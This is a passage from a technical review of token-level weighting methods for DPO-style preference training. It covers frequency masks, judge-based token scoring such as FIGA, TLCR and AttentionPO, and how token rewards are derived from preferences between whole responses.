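The second argument for the mask concerns gradient entanglement, the coupling that lets a preferred response lose probability while the margin improves. Saini and colleagues took saved checkpoints from ordinary DPO training and computed the gradient of each response's log-probability, both with all tokens and with only the retained ones. At every checkpoint they measured, the mask lowered the average cosine between the preferred and rejected gradients, meaning they pointed less in the same direction.

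It doesn't follow that the preferred response gains probability. Let $g_w$ be the full gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, and let $\tilde g_w$ and $\tilde g_l$ be the gradients that use only retained tokens. A step with the mask moves the parameters along $\tilde g_w - \tilde g_l$, so the preferred response as a whole changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, \tilde g_w \rangle - \langle g_w, \tilde g_l \rangle\right)$$

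where $C$ is again the step size times $\beta$ times the gate. The cosine between $\tilde g_w$ and $\tilde g_l$ does not appear in this expression. It does appear in the change for the retained tokens alone, which is $C(\|\tilde g_w\|^2 - \langle \tilde g_w, \tilde g_l \rangle)$. So a lower cosine makes it easier for "Canberra" and the other kept tokens to gain probability as a group, provided that the lengths of the gradients don't change unfavourably. The masked tokens can still become less probable, and the margin no longer registers it when they do. Saini and colleagues are careful here and call the measurement a diagnostic for a possible mechanism.

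### Training results and their controls

On AlpacaEval 2, the mask raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50.43 percent with DPO to 53.06 percent, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.72 to 52.78 percent. The gains on Arena-Hard were 1.6 and 1.3 points. Saini and colleagues also report that the mask scored higher than the other token-level methods they trained.

They tested variants on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column below gives the average score from FsFairX, another reward model.

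| Training rule | Length-controlled win rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no mask | 50.43% | 2.15 |
| 50 random types masked | 50.18% | 2.14 |
| 50 mid-frequency types masked | 49.72% | 2.11 |
| 50 low-frequency types masked | 49.55% | 2.14 |
| Soft weights, higher for rarer types | 50.62% | 2.16 |
| About 25 most frequent types masked | 48.15% | 1.65 |
| About 50 most frequent types masked | 53.06% | 2.20 |
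| About 100 most frequent types masked | 42.70% | 1.44 |

The random mask drops very few terms because most types in the vocabulary are rare, so it does little to separate the benefit of good selection from the effect of dropping terms. Saini and colleagues calculated that a random selection needs about 20,900 types on average to cover as many tokens as the 52 most frequent types in the Qwen vocabulary. At that rate, 50 random types cover less than 0.1 percent of the text. The run with the random mask was therefore almost the same as plain DPO, and its score is mainly useful as a rough estimate of the noise.

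A proper control would train a model with about 36 percent of the tokens dropped at random. Saini and colleagues drew such random selections and compared their token counts, but did not train a model with them. Some of the gain could therefore come from the changed gate and the smaller number of terms, and could appear with many other masks.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, did train such controls for a different selector. Their method gives each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tokens whose penalty would work against the preferred responses. They trained Olmo-3-7B with a very small $\beta$, at which standard DPO collapsed. With their weights, the model averaged 47.8 percent over eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The average was 45.7 percent when every rejected token had the same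 weight of 0.489, and 44.5 percent with random weights. Weakening the penalty on all rejected tokens equally therefore recovered much of the stability, and selection added about two points. Because random weights did worse than uniform ones, a properly matched random mask, if tested, might score below DPO, which would make the frequency mask look better.

### The narrow optimum

In the ablation, masking the 25 most common types is worse than masking none, masking 50 is better, and masking 100 is much worse. This pattern is odd for a method based on the idea that common tokens are noise. The 26th to 50th types each make up between 0.2 and 0.41 percent of the tokens, so together they cover 5 to 10 percent. The first 25 therefore account for at least 70 percent of the text masked at 50 types. If masking common tokens helped because they are noise, masking these 25 should have brought most of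 the benefit.

On the published list for Llama 3, the second group of types includes "can", "you", "your", "on", the equals sign and several digits. These types don't obviously explain why dropping "the" and the comma lowers the score by two points, but dropping "can" and "your" as well produces a gain. The soft weights apply the same idea about frequency without a sharp cutoff, and they gained only 0.2 points over DPO.

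Evaluation noise can't account for swings of five and ten points, because the stated uncertainty of the main results is about 0.65 points. Training runs can also vary, and Saini and colleagues don't report repeated runs for each threshold. Either the method is very sensitive to the threshold, its only setting, or some of these runs went wrong for other reasons. Either way, a developer applying the rule to new data can't reliably choose the threshold in advance.

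The threshold may have been fitted to the benchmark. Saini and colleagues compared the three thresholds on AlpacaEval 2, and their main result on the same benchmark uses the best one. They describe no separate validation set. If three options are equally good and each score has an error of 0.65 points, the best score will be about half a point too high on average. That is much less than the 2.6-point gain over DPO, so choosing the best threshold probably didn't produce the gain on its own. Qwen2.5 also gained three points with the same threshold, and they report no search over thresholds for that model, which gives some further support. However, the overestimate would be larger if scores varied more between training runs than the stated uncertainty suggests. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

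### Related rules for common and shared text

The nearest independent test concerns tokens that both responses share, whether or not those tokens are common. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a therapist in Chinese-language conversations with autistic children. They wanted the model to stop agreeing with a child's mistakes, such as the claim that excavators have wings. In each training pair, one response was a light edit of the other, so they could mark the shared passages and weight them differently from the edited ones.

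Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with DPO avoided such agreement in 86.81 percent of the 182 test cases. Setting the weight of shared tokens to zero in both responses raised this to 87.91 percent, a difference of two cases. A softer rule, which halved the weight of shared tokens and doubled the weight of edited tokens in the rejected response only, reached 92.31 percent. Lai and colleagues think that shared tokens anchor the rest of the response and that removing them altogether loses this benefit.

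Yet the hard mask mostly fixed another problem. DPO had increased the average answer length from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and many answers repeated the same question over and over. With the mask, answers averaged 9.3 tokens and rarely repeated themselves. This fits the idea that training on shared text does damage, although these short, nearly identical responses are very different from the chat answers in UltraFeedback.

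*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its method, OTPO, gives more weight to content with a close match in the other response, on the grounds that both responses are likely to contain the direct answer to the question. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, OTPO tied with DPO on two of the three models and beat it by about three points on Qwen2.5. Their data therefore do not show that shared content is always noise.

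*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) applies a much narrower mask, which removes only the opening that the two responses share. This should change nothing in plain DPO, because a shared opening cancels out. It could matter in a variant that averages over response length.

Another frequency rule comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict a text and there are no preference pairs. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep every token in the loss and weight it by a formula from document search:

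$$w'(v) = \text{tf}(v) \cdot \left[ \log \frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}(v)} + 1 \right]$$

The term frequency tf is the number of times the type occurs in the current passage, and the document frequency df is the number of the last $N$ passages that contain it. The weights are then rescaled to an average of 1. Memorisation was measured by planting 100 passages ten times each in the training data and checking how much of them the model could continue word for word. Across five models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, the longest matching stretch was on average 14 percent shorter than with equal weights.

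Li and colleagues attribute the reduced memorisation to lower weights on words like "the", but their formula may give such words higher weights. In their memorisation experiment, $N$ is 128, so a name that occurs once, in a single passage, gets a weight of $\log(129/2) + 1 = 5.2$. If "the" occurs in every passage, its bracketed term is 1, and twelve occurrences in the current passage give it a weight of 12, more than twice that of the name. The experiment shows that these weights reduce memorisation, but not that giving common words less weight is the reason.

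### Digits, end markers and small words

The most obvious risk of a frequency mask is that it drops common tokens that matter a great deal. The complete list of masked tokens that Saini and colleagues published contains the digits 1 to 4 for Llama 3 and 0 to 5 for Qwen2.5. However, that list comes from a count with longer length limits than the count used for training, and a shorter table of masked types shows no digits, so the masks used in training may not have dropped them.

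Suppose the mask drops the digits 1, 2 and 3 but keeps 7. A user asks for 7 + 5, the preferred response is "The answer is 12." and the rejected one is "The answer is 13." Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so the mask drops every token that differs. Only "answer" remains, and it has the same context in both responses, so its terms cancel. The margin stays at zero, and the pair has no effect on training. If the rejected answer were 17, the 7 would remain, and training would make the wrong digit less probable without directly making the right one more probable. For a question where 17 was right and 12 wrong, training would make the right digit more probable without directly making the wrong one less probable.

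In longer solutions, the surrounding words would still supply a gradient, but many of the numbers would drop out of the score. The chat benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this, and Saini and colleagues report no mathematics benchmark. Training on mostly arithmetic would make the problem worse, because the mask is built from the training data, where digits would be among the most common token types.

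The end marker, a special token that signals where a response stops, is also on the list. It occurs once per response, so its frequency is roughly one divided by the average response length. The mask therefore includes it only if responses average fewer than 500 tokens. In the Qwen2.5 count, they averaged about 400. Lai and colleagues found that DPO made their model less likely to produce the end marker after a complete answer. Masking the marker would stop training from directly changing its probability, which might protect the model from this effect, but it would also remove the direct reward for stopping in the right place.

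Two answers can also differ only in a small word. Suppose a job advert asks for a degree and two years of experience. A correct summary says "a degree and two years of experience", and an incorrect one says "a degree or two years of experience". The mask drops both "and" and "or". It keeps "two", "years" and "experience", which training makes more probable after "and" and less probable after "or". In the simplified model of Yuan and colleagues, shared words after such a difference become less probable, while the decisive word becomes more probable. Here the mask would remove the decisive word and keep most of the words after it. Such pairs are probably rare when a model writes two answers of several hundred tokens each, but they are much more common in datasets built from small edits.

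A lower threshold or a list of protected words would solve some of these cases, but no rule based on token types can treat two occurrences of the same type differently. Dutulescu and colleagues give the example of a rejected chemistry answer that uses "acid" several times, sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly. Their gradient-based rule gave the correct occurrences a low penalty and the incorrect ones a high penalty. The Canberra pair presents the same problem, since "Sydney" is correct after "not" and incorrect after "is", but a frequency count gives both occurrences the same weight.

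## Scoring tokens with a judge model

A judge model can take the meaning of a sentence into account, unlike a frequency count. Researchers have asked judges to grade individual words, or to correct a bad answer so that the edits show which tokens were wrong. More recently, they have recorded what happens inside a judge's network while it compares two answers.

### Grading words directly

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the simplest request by asking ChatGPT how much the words in a good response affected its quality. They rescaled its scores to between 0.7 and 1.3, and gave 0.3 to words that ChatGPT didn't mention. In a second version, every word with a non-zero score got 1 and the rest got 0. They then did ordinary fine-tuning on the good responses, but multiplied each token's log-probability by its score. When a word consists of several tokens, the natural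 rule is to give each of them the word's score.

The default score has a large effect. If ChatGPT names ten one-token words in a 300-token response and gives each the top score, those words have a total weight of 13, while the other 290 tokens have a total weight of 87. Most of the training signal still comes from words the judge did not name. But with a default of 0, training ignores any important word the judge leaves out.

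In the Canberra answer, a judge would almost certainly name "Canberra", and might name "not Sydney" as a useful correction of a common mistake. It would probably skip the comma, which looks trivial in the finished text. But the policy writes from left to right, so it can write "not Sydney" only after choosing a comma over a full stop. Suppose again that the comma has a probability of 20 percent and "not" then has 60 percent, so the policy begins the correction in 12 percent of its answers. Raising "not" to 90 percent would increase this to only 18 percent, while raising the comma to 60 percent would increase it to 36 percent. The comma therefore deserves much of the credit if the correction improved the answer, and none if it was padding.

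The grades worked badly in training. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the two versions trained on them averaged 31.4 and 31.6 across seven measures, slightly below the 31.7 of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. A version trained with a rule based on edits averaged 34.2. More than two thirds of its lead over the graded versions came from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The judge was also the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which was much weaker than current models.

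### Correcting an answer and labelling the edits

The edit-based rule comes from FIGA, Guo and colleagues' own method. Alpaca-7B first answers a prompt. If a reward model scores this answer much lower than one from an existing dataset, ChatGPT receives both and makes minor corrections to Alpaca's answer. An algorithm then finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original answer into the corrected one. Training raises the log-probability of the new tokens with coefficient 1, lowers that of the removed tokens with coefficient 0.5, and ignores unchanged tokens.

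FIGA has no gate, so nothing limits how far training can lower the probability of a removed token. Guo and colleagues therefore penalised only removed tokens with a probability above about 55 percent. FIGA averaged 34.9 with this filter and 28.1 without it, compared with 32.7 for DPO.

Small edits can still produce wrong labels. A judge could correct "The capital is Sydney." in two ways:

| Token | Corrected to "The capital is Canberra." | Corrected to "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney." |
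|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Raised | Raised |
| Comma | Absent | Raised |
| "not" | Absent | Raised |
| The wrong "Sydney" | Lowered | Ignored |

For the longer correction, the smallest set of edits inserts "Canberra", the comma and "not" before "Sydney". The algorithm therefore treats the incorrect "Sydney" as unchanged, even though the correction now negates it. It also gives the comma the same label as "Canberra". Asking for as few changes as possible makes the shorter correction more likely, but then the training data contain no comma to reinforce.

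### Training a scorer on the corrections

Calling a large judge for every new response takes a lot of compute. Two methods from 2024 instead used a judge's corrections to train a smaller model that scores tokens.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, worked on mathematics and question answering, where the training data include correct solutions. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, located the first wrong step in a faulty solution and rewrote the solution from there, and a smaller model learned to do the same. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model sees the correct solution and computes a probability $P_t$ for each token that the policy wrote. The token reward is

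$$r_t = \text{clip}(P_t - 0.5,\ a,\ b)$$

where clip cuts off values below $a$ or above $b$. The limits are -0.1 and 0 for a wrong solution, and 0 and 0.5 for a correct one. The reward then multiplies the token's gradient term, together with a factor that limits how far the policy moves.

If this scorer gave the incorrect answer "Sydney" a probability of 2 percent, the difference of -0.48 would become -0.1. The words before it, at perhaps 99 percent, would get 0, so training would penalise only the mistake. The rule is less selective for a correct answer because it rewards any token to which the scorer gives a high probability. "The" and "is" could get as much reward as "Canberra", and the comma would get none if its probability were below 50 percent.

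Chen and colleagues call the full method RLMEC. On four question-answering tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.9 percent before this training. RLMEC raised the average to 62.1 percent and DPO raised it to 60.4 percent, while FIGA, the edit-based method, lowered it to 54.9 percent. On mathematics, RLMEC raised the average from 37.0 to 38.2 percent, while DPO lowered it to 24.5 percent.

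However, the token rewards contributed little to these results. When Chen and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model without the token-level signal, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three tests and rose by 0.2 on a fourth. Removing a separate part of the loss, which trains the policy to imitate the corrected solutions, had a far larger effect, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 58.2 to 7.4 percent.

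*TLCR* (2024) applied the approach to general chat. GPT-4 reads both responses in a preference pair, reasons about why one is better, and minimally edits the rejected one. Added tokens get the label 1, removed tokens 0 and unchanged tokens 0.5. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict these labels from the preceding text, and its prediction $D_t$ becomes the token reward $r_t = 2D_t - 1$, which runs from -1 to 1.

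The policy then trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In PPO, a token's coefficient depends on the rewards of later tokens as well as its own, so the comma can receive credit for a good continuation even if its own reward is zero.

Trained this way, Llama-2-7B scored 5.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.33 for DPO and 4.68 for PPO with a single reward per response. Rounding the token rewards to -1, 0 or 1 reduced the score to 4.89. GPT-4 both supplied the corrections and graded the benchmark, which may have favoured the method. But five human annotators compared four models' answers to 100 prompts and gave TLCR's answers 45 percent of their votes, though the comparison did not include DPO.

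The trained scorer matched 81.4 percent of held-out labels from GPT-4's edits, which shows only that a small model can learn to predict which tokens GPT-4 would edit. *TLCR* presents the result as evidence of agreement with human preferences, but no human labelled the tokens.

Token rewards also affected answer length. Training with only positive rewards made the policy's answers longer, because each additional good token added to the total reward, while training with only negative rewards made them shorter.

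Later work tried to do without an outside judge. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) raise concerns about the cost and reliability of AI annotators. They describe T-REG (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) as getting token rewards by running a model several times with altered prompts. This removes the need for an external judge, but the extra runs take compute.

### AttentionPO

In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the model they are about to train as the judge. Their method, AttentionPO, asks the model which of two responses is better and uses the model's attention weights as token scores, instead of asking it which tokens matter.

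In each layer, a language model uses attention to update its internal state at each position with a mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The attention weights are the proportions of the mixture, so they are never negative and add up to 1. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights.

The reference model receives the prompt and both responses, but not the dataset's preference label, and must answer with a single token, "A" or "B". Huang and colleagues record the attention from this verdict token to every response token in the last layer and average it over the heads. They then swap the two responses, run the model again and average the two results. They rescale the resulting token weights so they add up to 1 within each response.

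The first token of a response tends to receive a lot of attention whatever it is, a phenomenon known as an attention sink. In responses of at least five tokens, Huang and colleagues therefore give it the average weight and rescale the others. If $a_t$ is the final weight of a token in a response of $|y|$ tokens, its coefficient in the DPO margin is

$$w_t = |y|\, a_t$$

The coefficients average 1, as in DPO, so a long response keeps its larger total weight.

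Suppose "Canberra" receives attention of 0.030 in one pass and 0.018 in the other, an average of 0.024, and all the tokens after "The" receive 0.0525 in total. "The" gets a weight of 1/8, and the other seven tokens share the remaining 7/8. "Canberra" gets a weight of 0.024/0.0525 × 7/8 = 0.4 and a coefficient of 3.2. If the comma's coefficient is 0.4, each update weights the gradient for "Canberra" eight times as heavily as the gradient for the comma.

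Since each response has its own weights, a shared opening no longer cancels out reliably. A shared first token still does because its coefficient is 1 in both responses.

The judge tokenizes a response in a different context from the one used in training, so a few tokens at the edges of the response may not match. A matching algorithm usually pairs more than 95 percent of the tokens, and the rest get a coefficient of 0.

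In practice, the weights are very uneven. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the highest token weight in a preferred response averaged 0.09. In a response of average length, 357 tokens, that would be a coefficient of about 33, although short responses inflate the average weight.

Weights this uneven undermine the method's theoretical guarantee. DPO's derivation doesn't carry over exactly when tokens have different weights, and Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. It bounds the distance between the policy they derive and the true optimum, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1:

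$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta C}{2}} \left( \sqrt{L_1 + L_2} + \sqrt{L_1 + L_3} \right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference between a coefficient and 1, $C$ is the largest absolute token log-ratio, and $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the average response lengths of the three policies in the proof. Even with $C$ as small as 0.01, the bound is about 21 when $\delta = 32$ and each average length is 350 tokens, so the case for AttentionPO depends on its experimental results.

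### How AttentionPO compares with DPO

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning, called "base" below. GPT-4o-mini judged all the benchmarks.

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, before training | 33.6% | 32.6% | 6.78 | 37.6% |
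| Instruct, DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Instruct, SimPO | 56.8% | 47.7% | 6.51 | 54.9% |
| Instruct, AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Base, before training | 9.2% | 4.6% | 5.47 | 9.9% |
| Base, DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| Base, SimPO | 32.3% | 29.1% | 6.13 | 47.0% |
| Base, AttentionPO | 21.6% | 20.2% | 6.52 | 49.7% |

AttentionPO's gain of almost 12 points over DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 occurred only with the instruct model. With the base model, it was no better than DPO on that benchmark and well behind SimPO. With a third model, based on Mistral 7B, it beat DPO by 3.8 points on that benchmark but scored half a point lower on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluations three times with similar results, but they used the same trained models each time, so they did not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

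Scoring the tokens adds two forward passes per pair, each covering both responses. The reference model doesn't change, so a developer can compute the weights once and store them. This takes much less compute than having a large external model rewrite every response.

Huang and colleagues also tested explicit grades by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to split each response into short parts and rate each part from 1 (filler) to 5 (critical content). The model often failed to reproduce the text it was grading, so they kept only the pairs in which at least 90 percent of each response had a matching grade. This left 10,111 of about 60,000 pairs.

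Training on these pairs for five epochs gave 58.0 percent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, close to AttentionPO's score, and 61.4 percent on Arena-Hard, nine points above AttentionPO. Five epochs on 10,111 pairs use roughly as many training examples as one epoch on the full set, but the data differ, so a fair comparison would train AttentionPO on the same pairs. Even so, the poor results with ChatGPT's grades in 2023 no longer look like a reason to reject explicit grading.

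### What the attention weights measure

A common objection to scoring tokens by attention is that attention may not show what caused a verdict. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that changed a network's attention weights without changing its predictions. By the last layer, the state at each position also contains information from earlier positions. The verdict might depend on the state at the full stop after "Canberra" because that state summarises the whole sentence, and AttentionPO would then reinforce the full stop. Other researchers reply that attention is still a useful, if incomplete, signal, and Huang and colleagues say they don't assume it is interpretable.

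The most heavily weighted tokens reported for the base model include "True", "False", "Yes" and "No". This is only weak evidence that the weights reflect content, because the weights in every response add up to 1. Tokens in a five-token answer therefore average 0.2, while those in a 300-token answer average about 0.003. Words like "True" are typical of very short answers, so they would rank high even if attention were uniform.

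A better test is to train a model with another model's attention weights. When Huang and colleagues trained the base model with the instruct model's weights, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.6 to 27.0 percent and its Arena-Hard score from 49.7 to 58.2 percent. The instruct model trained with the base model's weights had a length-controlled win rate of only 48.5 percent, about the same as with DPO. The gain therefore depends on which weights the method uses, not just on the weights being uneven.

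This still doesn't show that the useful weights come from comparing the two responses. In a test of five layers, the last worked best and the first came second, ahead of the middle layers. In the first layer, the positions have not yet exchanged information, so a token's attention score depends on its type and its distance from the verdict, and cannot reflect whether the token makes the answer right or wrong. If such weights work fairly well, some of AttentionPO's benefit may come from giving more weight to certain token types, much as a frequency mask does.

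Two further experiments would help, neither of which Huang and colleagues report. One is to replace heavily weighted tokens and check whether the verdict changes more often than it does after replacing lightly weighted ones. The other is to record attention while the model reads the same text for a different purpose, such as counting words.

AttentionPO takes the direction of training from the dataset's labels and uses the attention weights whichever response the judge picks, so an incorrect verdict is less of a problem than it seems. For example, a judge that wrongly picked Sydney as the capital of Australia might still attend most to "Canberra" and "Sydney", which are the right tokens to weight.

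### Position and length bias

Judges may favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Swapping the order of the responses and rescaling the weights within each one prevent this bias from giving one response more total weight, but they don't remove position effects inside a response. If the verdict token attends most to nearby text, the end of each response gets extra weight when that response comes second, and part of that extra weight remains in both responses after the two passes are averaged. The correction for the first token only addresses the start.

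A judge model's bias toward long answers affects FIGA and AttentionPO differently. A judge that corrects answers can insert unnecessary detail, and FIGA would reinforce every inserted token at full strength. Guo and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to correct four faults, one of which was a lack of detail. AttentionPO adds no text and doesn't use the judge's verdict as a label, so the bias can only change how the weight is spread within a response.

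Answer length also complicates the evaluation. On Arena-Hard, where AttentionPO led by 11 points with the base model, its answers averaged 1,157 tokens, 26 percent more than the 921 after DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length turned AttentionPO's 2.5-point lead into a 1.3-point deficit. For the instruct model, where AttentionPO had its largest gain, the average lengths on Arena-Hard were much closer, at 553 tokens for AttentionPO and 533 for DPO.

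## How a preference between whole responses yields token rewards

The Canberra pair has thirteen tokens but only one label, which doesn't show which tokens decided it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A judge model addresses it by reading the text, but some selectors score each token from the preference data alone. They train a model with DPO and use its token log-ratios as token rewards, which are numbers for how much each token contributed to the quality of the response.

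*From r to Q* and *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) both gave a mathematical argument for this. Yang and colleagues adapted the argument for SePO.

### From response rewards to log-ratios

The argument treats writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the decision is which token $y_t$ to write next. Appending that token gives the next state, $s_{t+1}$, and the sequence ends with the end marker. Suppose that each token earns a reward and that the reward of the response is the sum:

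$$r(x,y) = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, what matters is then the difference between the two sums.

The policy should collect as much reward as possible, but it pays a penalty of $\beta$ times the log-ratio at each token. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state, which is the highest expected total of rewards minus penalties that a policy can still collect from there. After the end marker, the value is zero. Writing $y_t$ earns $r(s_t, y_t)$ now and leaves $V(s_{t+1})$ to collect later. The policy that best trades this total against the penalty is

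$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

where subtracting $V(s_t)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and writing $a_t$ for the token log-ratio, as before, gives

$$\beta a_t = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When we add this up over a response, every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first one remains:

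$$\beta \sum_t a_t = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t) - V(s_1)$$

$V(s_1)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels just as $Z(x)$ did. The optimal policy's margin therefore equals the difference in total reward, and DPO's loss is also the right loss for this token-by-token model.

Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that DPO fits a token reward proportional to the log-ratio, and that these token rewards account for the reward of the whole response. This follows, up to a constant for each prompt. They also write that this reward marks each token's contribution, but that doesn't follow, because a single log-ratio still contains $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in what the policy can expect from the rest of the response. These terms appear in their proof but cancel in the sum, so they are absent from the final formula. *From r to Q* more precisely identifies the log-ratio with an advantage, which measures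 how good a choice is relative to the value of the state in which the policy makes it.

### What the derivation assumes

The central assumption is that the response reward is a sum of terms, one per token. Yang and colleagues call this assumption mild. Any response reward can be written as such a sum, because the state before the last token already contains the rest of the response, so a reward function could give the last token the entire reward and every other token zero. The assumption can be wrong only if each term is supposed to measure its token's contribution. In "Canberra, not Sydney", for example, the correction is useful only once it is complete, so any division of its reward among the comma, "not" and "Sydney" is a convention.

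Token rewards can also be combined in ways other than a sum. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network to give each token a reward between 0 and 1, so that the combined rewards reproduced a ranking of whole texts. Since a sum of positive rewards favours long texts, they also used averages and soft versions of the maximum and minimum. A maximum makes sense when a text's quality depends mostly on one key token. DPO doesn't offer this choice, because the log-probability of a response is always the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

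The cancellations also require that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that the chosen token fully determines the next state. Zhong and colleagues show that an extra term remains if the next state is partly random. This doesn't affect ordinary text, but it would affect a model that calls a search engine with unpredictable results.

The derivation also assumes that the trained model is the optimal policy, which no real model is. A typical dataset has two responses per prompt, and training stops after a few passes at most. Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest log-ratios, which token selection depends on, keep changing during training. In one example pair in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), the log-ratios of a DPO model were nearly uniform. *TokenRatio* (2026) argues that DPO never explicitly enforces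 optimality at each token, and proposes a loss that models preferences between tokens directly.

Yang and colleagues offer a second theorem to justify training the scoring model on a small sample. They claim that a DPO model trained on a random subset of the data gives, on average, a reward estimate no higher than that of a model trained on all the data. In the proof, they assume that because the subset is an unbiased sample, the policy trained on it is an unbiased estimate of the full-data policy. This is doubtful because a trained policy isn't an average over its training examples. Even if the theorem holds, scores that are too low on average can still rank the tokens within a response wrongly.

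### The same preferences from different token rewards

Suppose all these assumptions hold and the supply of labels is unlimited. The labels still don't determine the token rewards. Take three possible answers to the question about Australia's capital, each three tokens long:

| Response | Token rewards, version A | Token rewards, version B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It / is / Canberra | 0, 0, 2 | 1.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 |
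| I / don't / know | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| It / is / Sydney | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, -1.5 | 0 |

Version B moves 1.5 points from the last token to "It" in every response that begins with "It is". The totals stay the same, so the preferences do too. In both versions, annotators prefer "It is Canberra" to "I don't know" with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73 percent. But a selector that keeps only the highest-reward token of the preferred response picks "Canberra" in version A and "It" in version B. We could not learn which version is right from any number of additional comparisons between complete responses.

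The general recipe is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. We assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with zero for finished responses, and change the rewards to

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms cancel in the sum, except for $\Phi(s_1)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example, $\Phi$ is 1.5 after "It" and after "It is", and zero everywhere else.

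Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions can't be distinguished using different kinds of data. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. It is therefore harmless when training an optimal policy, since potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not when picking the top tokens, as the example shows.

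### How DPO divides the reward

The log-ratios of an optimal DPO model are nevertheless definite numbers. Versions A and B lead to the same optimal policy and therefore to the same log-ratios. We can write them without mentioning token rewards at all. Let

$$U(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) \mid s\right]$$

$U(s)$ is a kind of average of the total reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the response from state $s$, with extra weight on high-reward endings. The equations above give $\beta a_t = U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$, so a token gets a high log-ratio if it raises $U$, which depends on the reference model.

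Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model starts with "It" or "I" with equal probability. The model always follows "It" with "is" and "I" with "don't know". The table compares a reference model that is unsure about the capital with one that nearly always gets it right.

| Token | Log-ratio if the reference model gives "Canberra" 50% | Log-ratio if it gives "Canberra" 95% |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.19 | 0.37 |
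| is | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| I | -0.24 | -0.59 |
| Sydney | -1.43 | -1.96 |

The annotators and their preferences are the same in both columns, but the top token of the preferred response changes from "Canberra" to "It". Once the model knows the capital, what matters is whether it answers at all. This division of credit is sensible for training, but it doesn't show why the annotators preferred the response. In both cases, they preferred it because it named the right city.

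The example also shows a limit on log-ratios. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token to which the reference model gives 95 percent can have a log-ratio of at most 0.05, however important it is. Log-ratios have no lower limit, so they may be better at identifying bad tokens in rejected responses than good ones in preferred responses. If a developer uses one model's log-ratios to choose tokens for another, as in SePO, the scores reflect the uncertainty of the first model's reference, and the second model may already give the chosen tokens high probability.

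Zero isn't a neutral score either. *From r to Q* shows that if the policy has changed at all, the average log-ratio must be negative on text sampled from the reference model. If the developer first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, as is common, this predicts that those responses become less probable on average. A selector that rejects every token with a negative score would then reject many ordinary ones.

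Other rules divide the same total differently. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) first splits the response reward among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence, with shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Such a rule cannot give tokens in the same response rewards of opposite sign, so it could not produce Version B's rewards of -1.5 for "Sydney" and 1.5 for "It".

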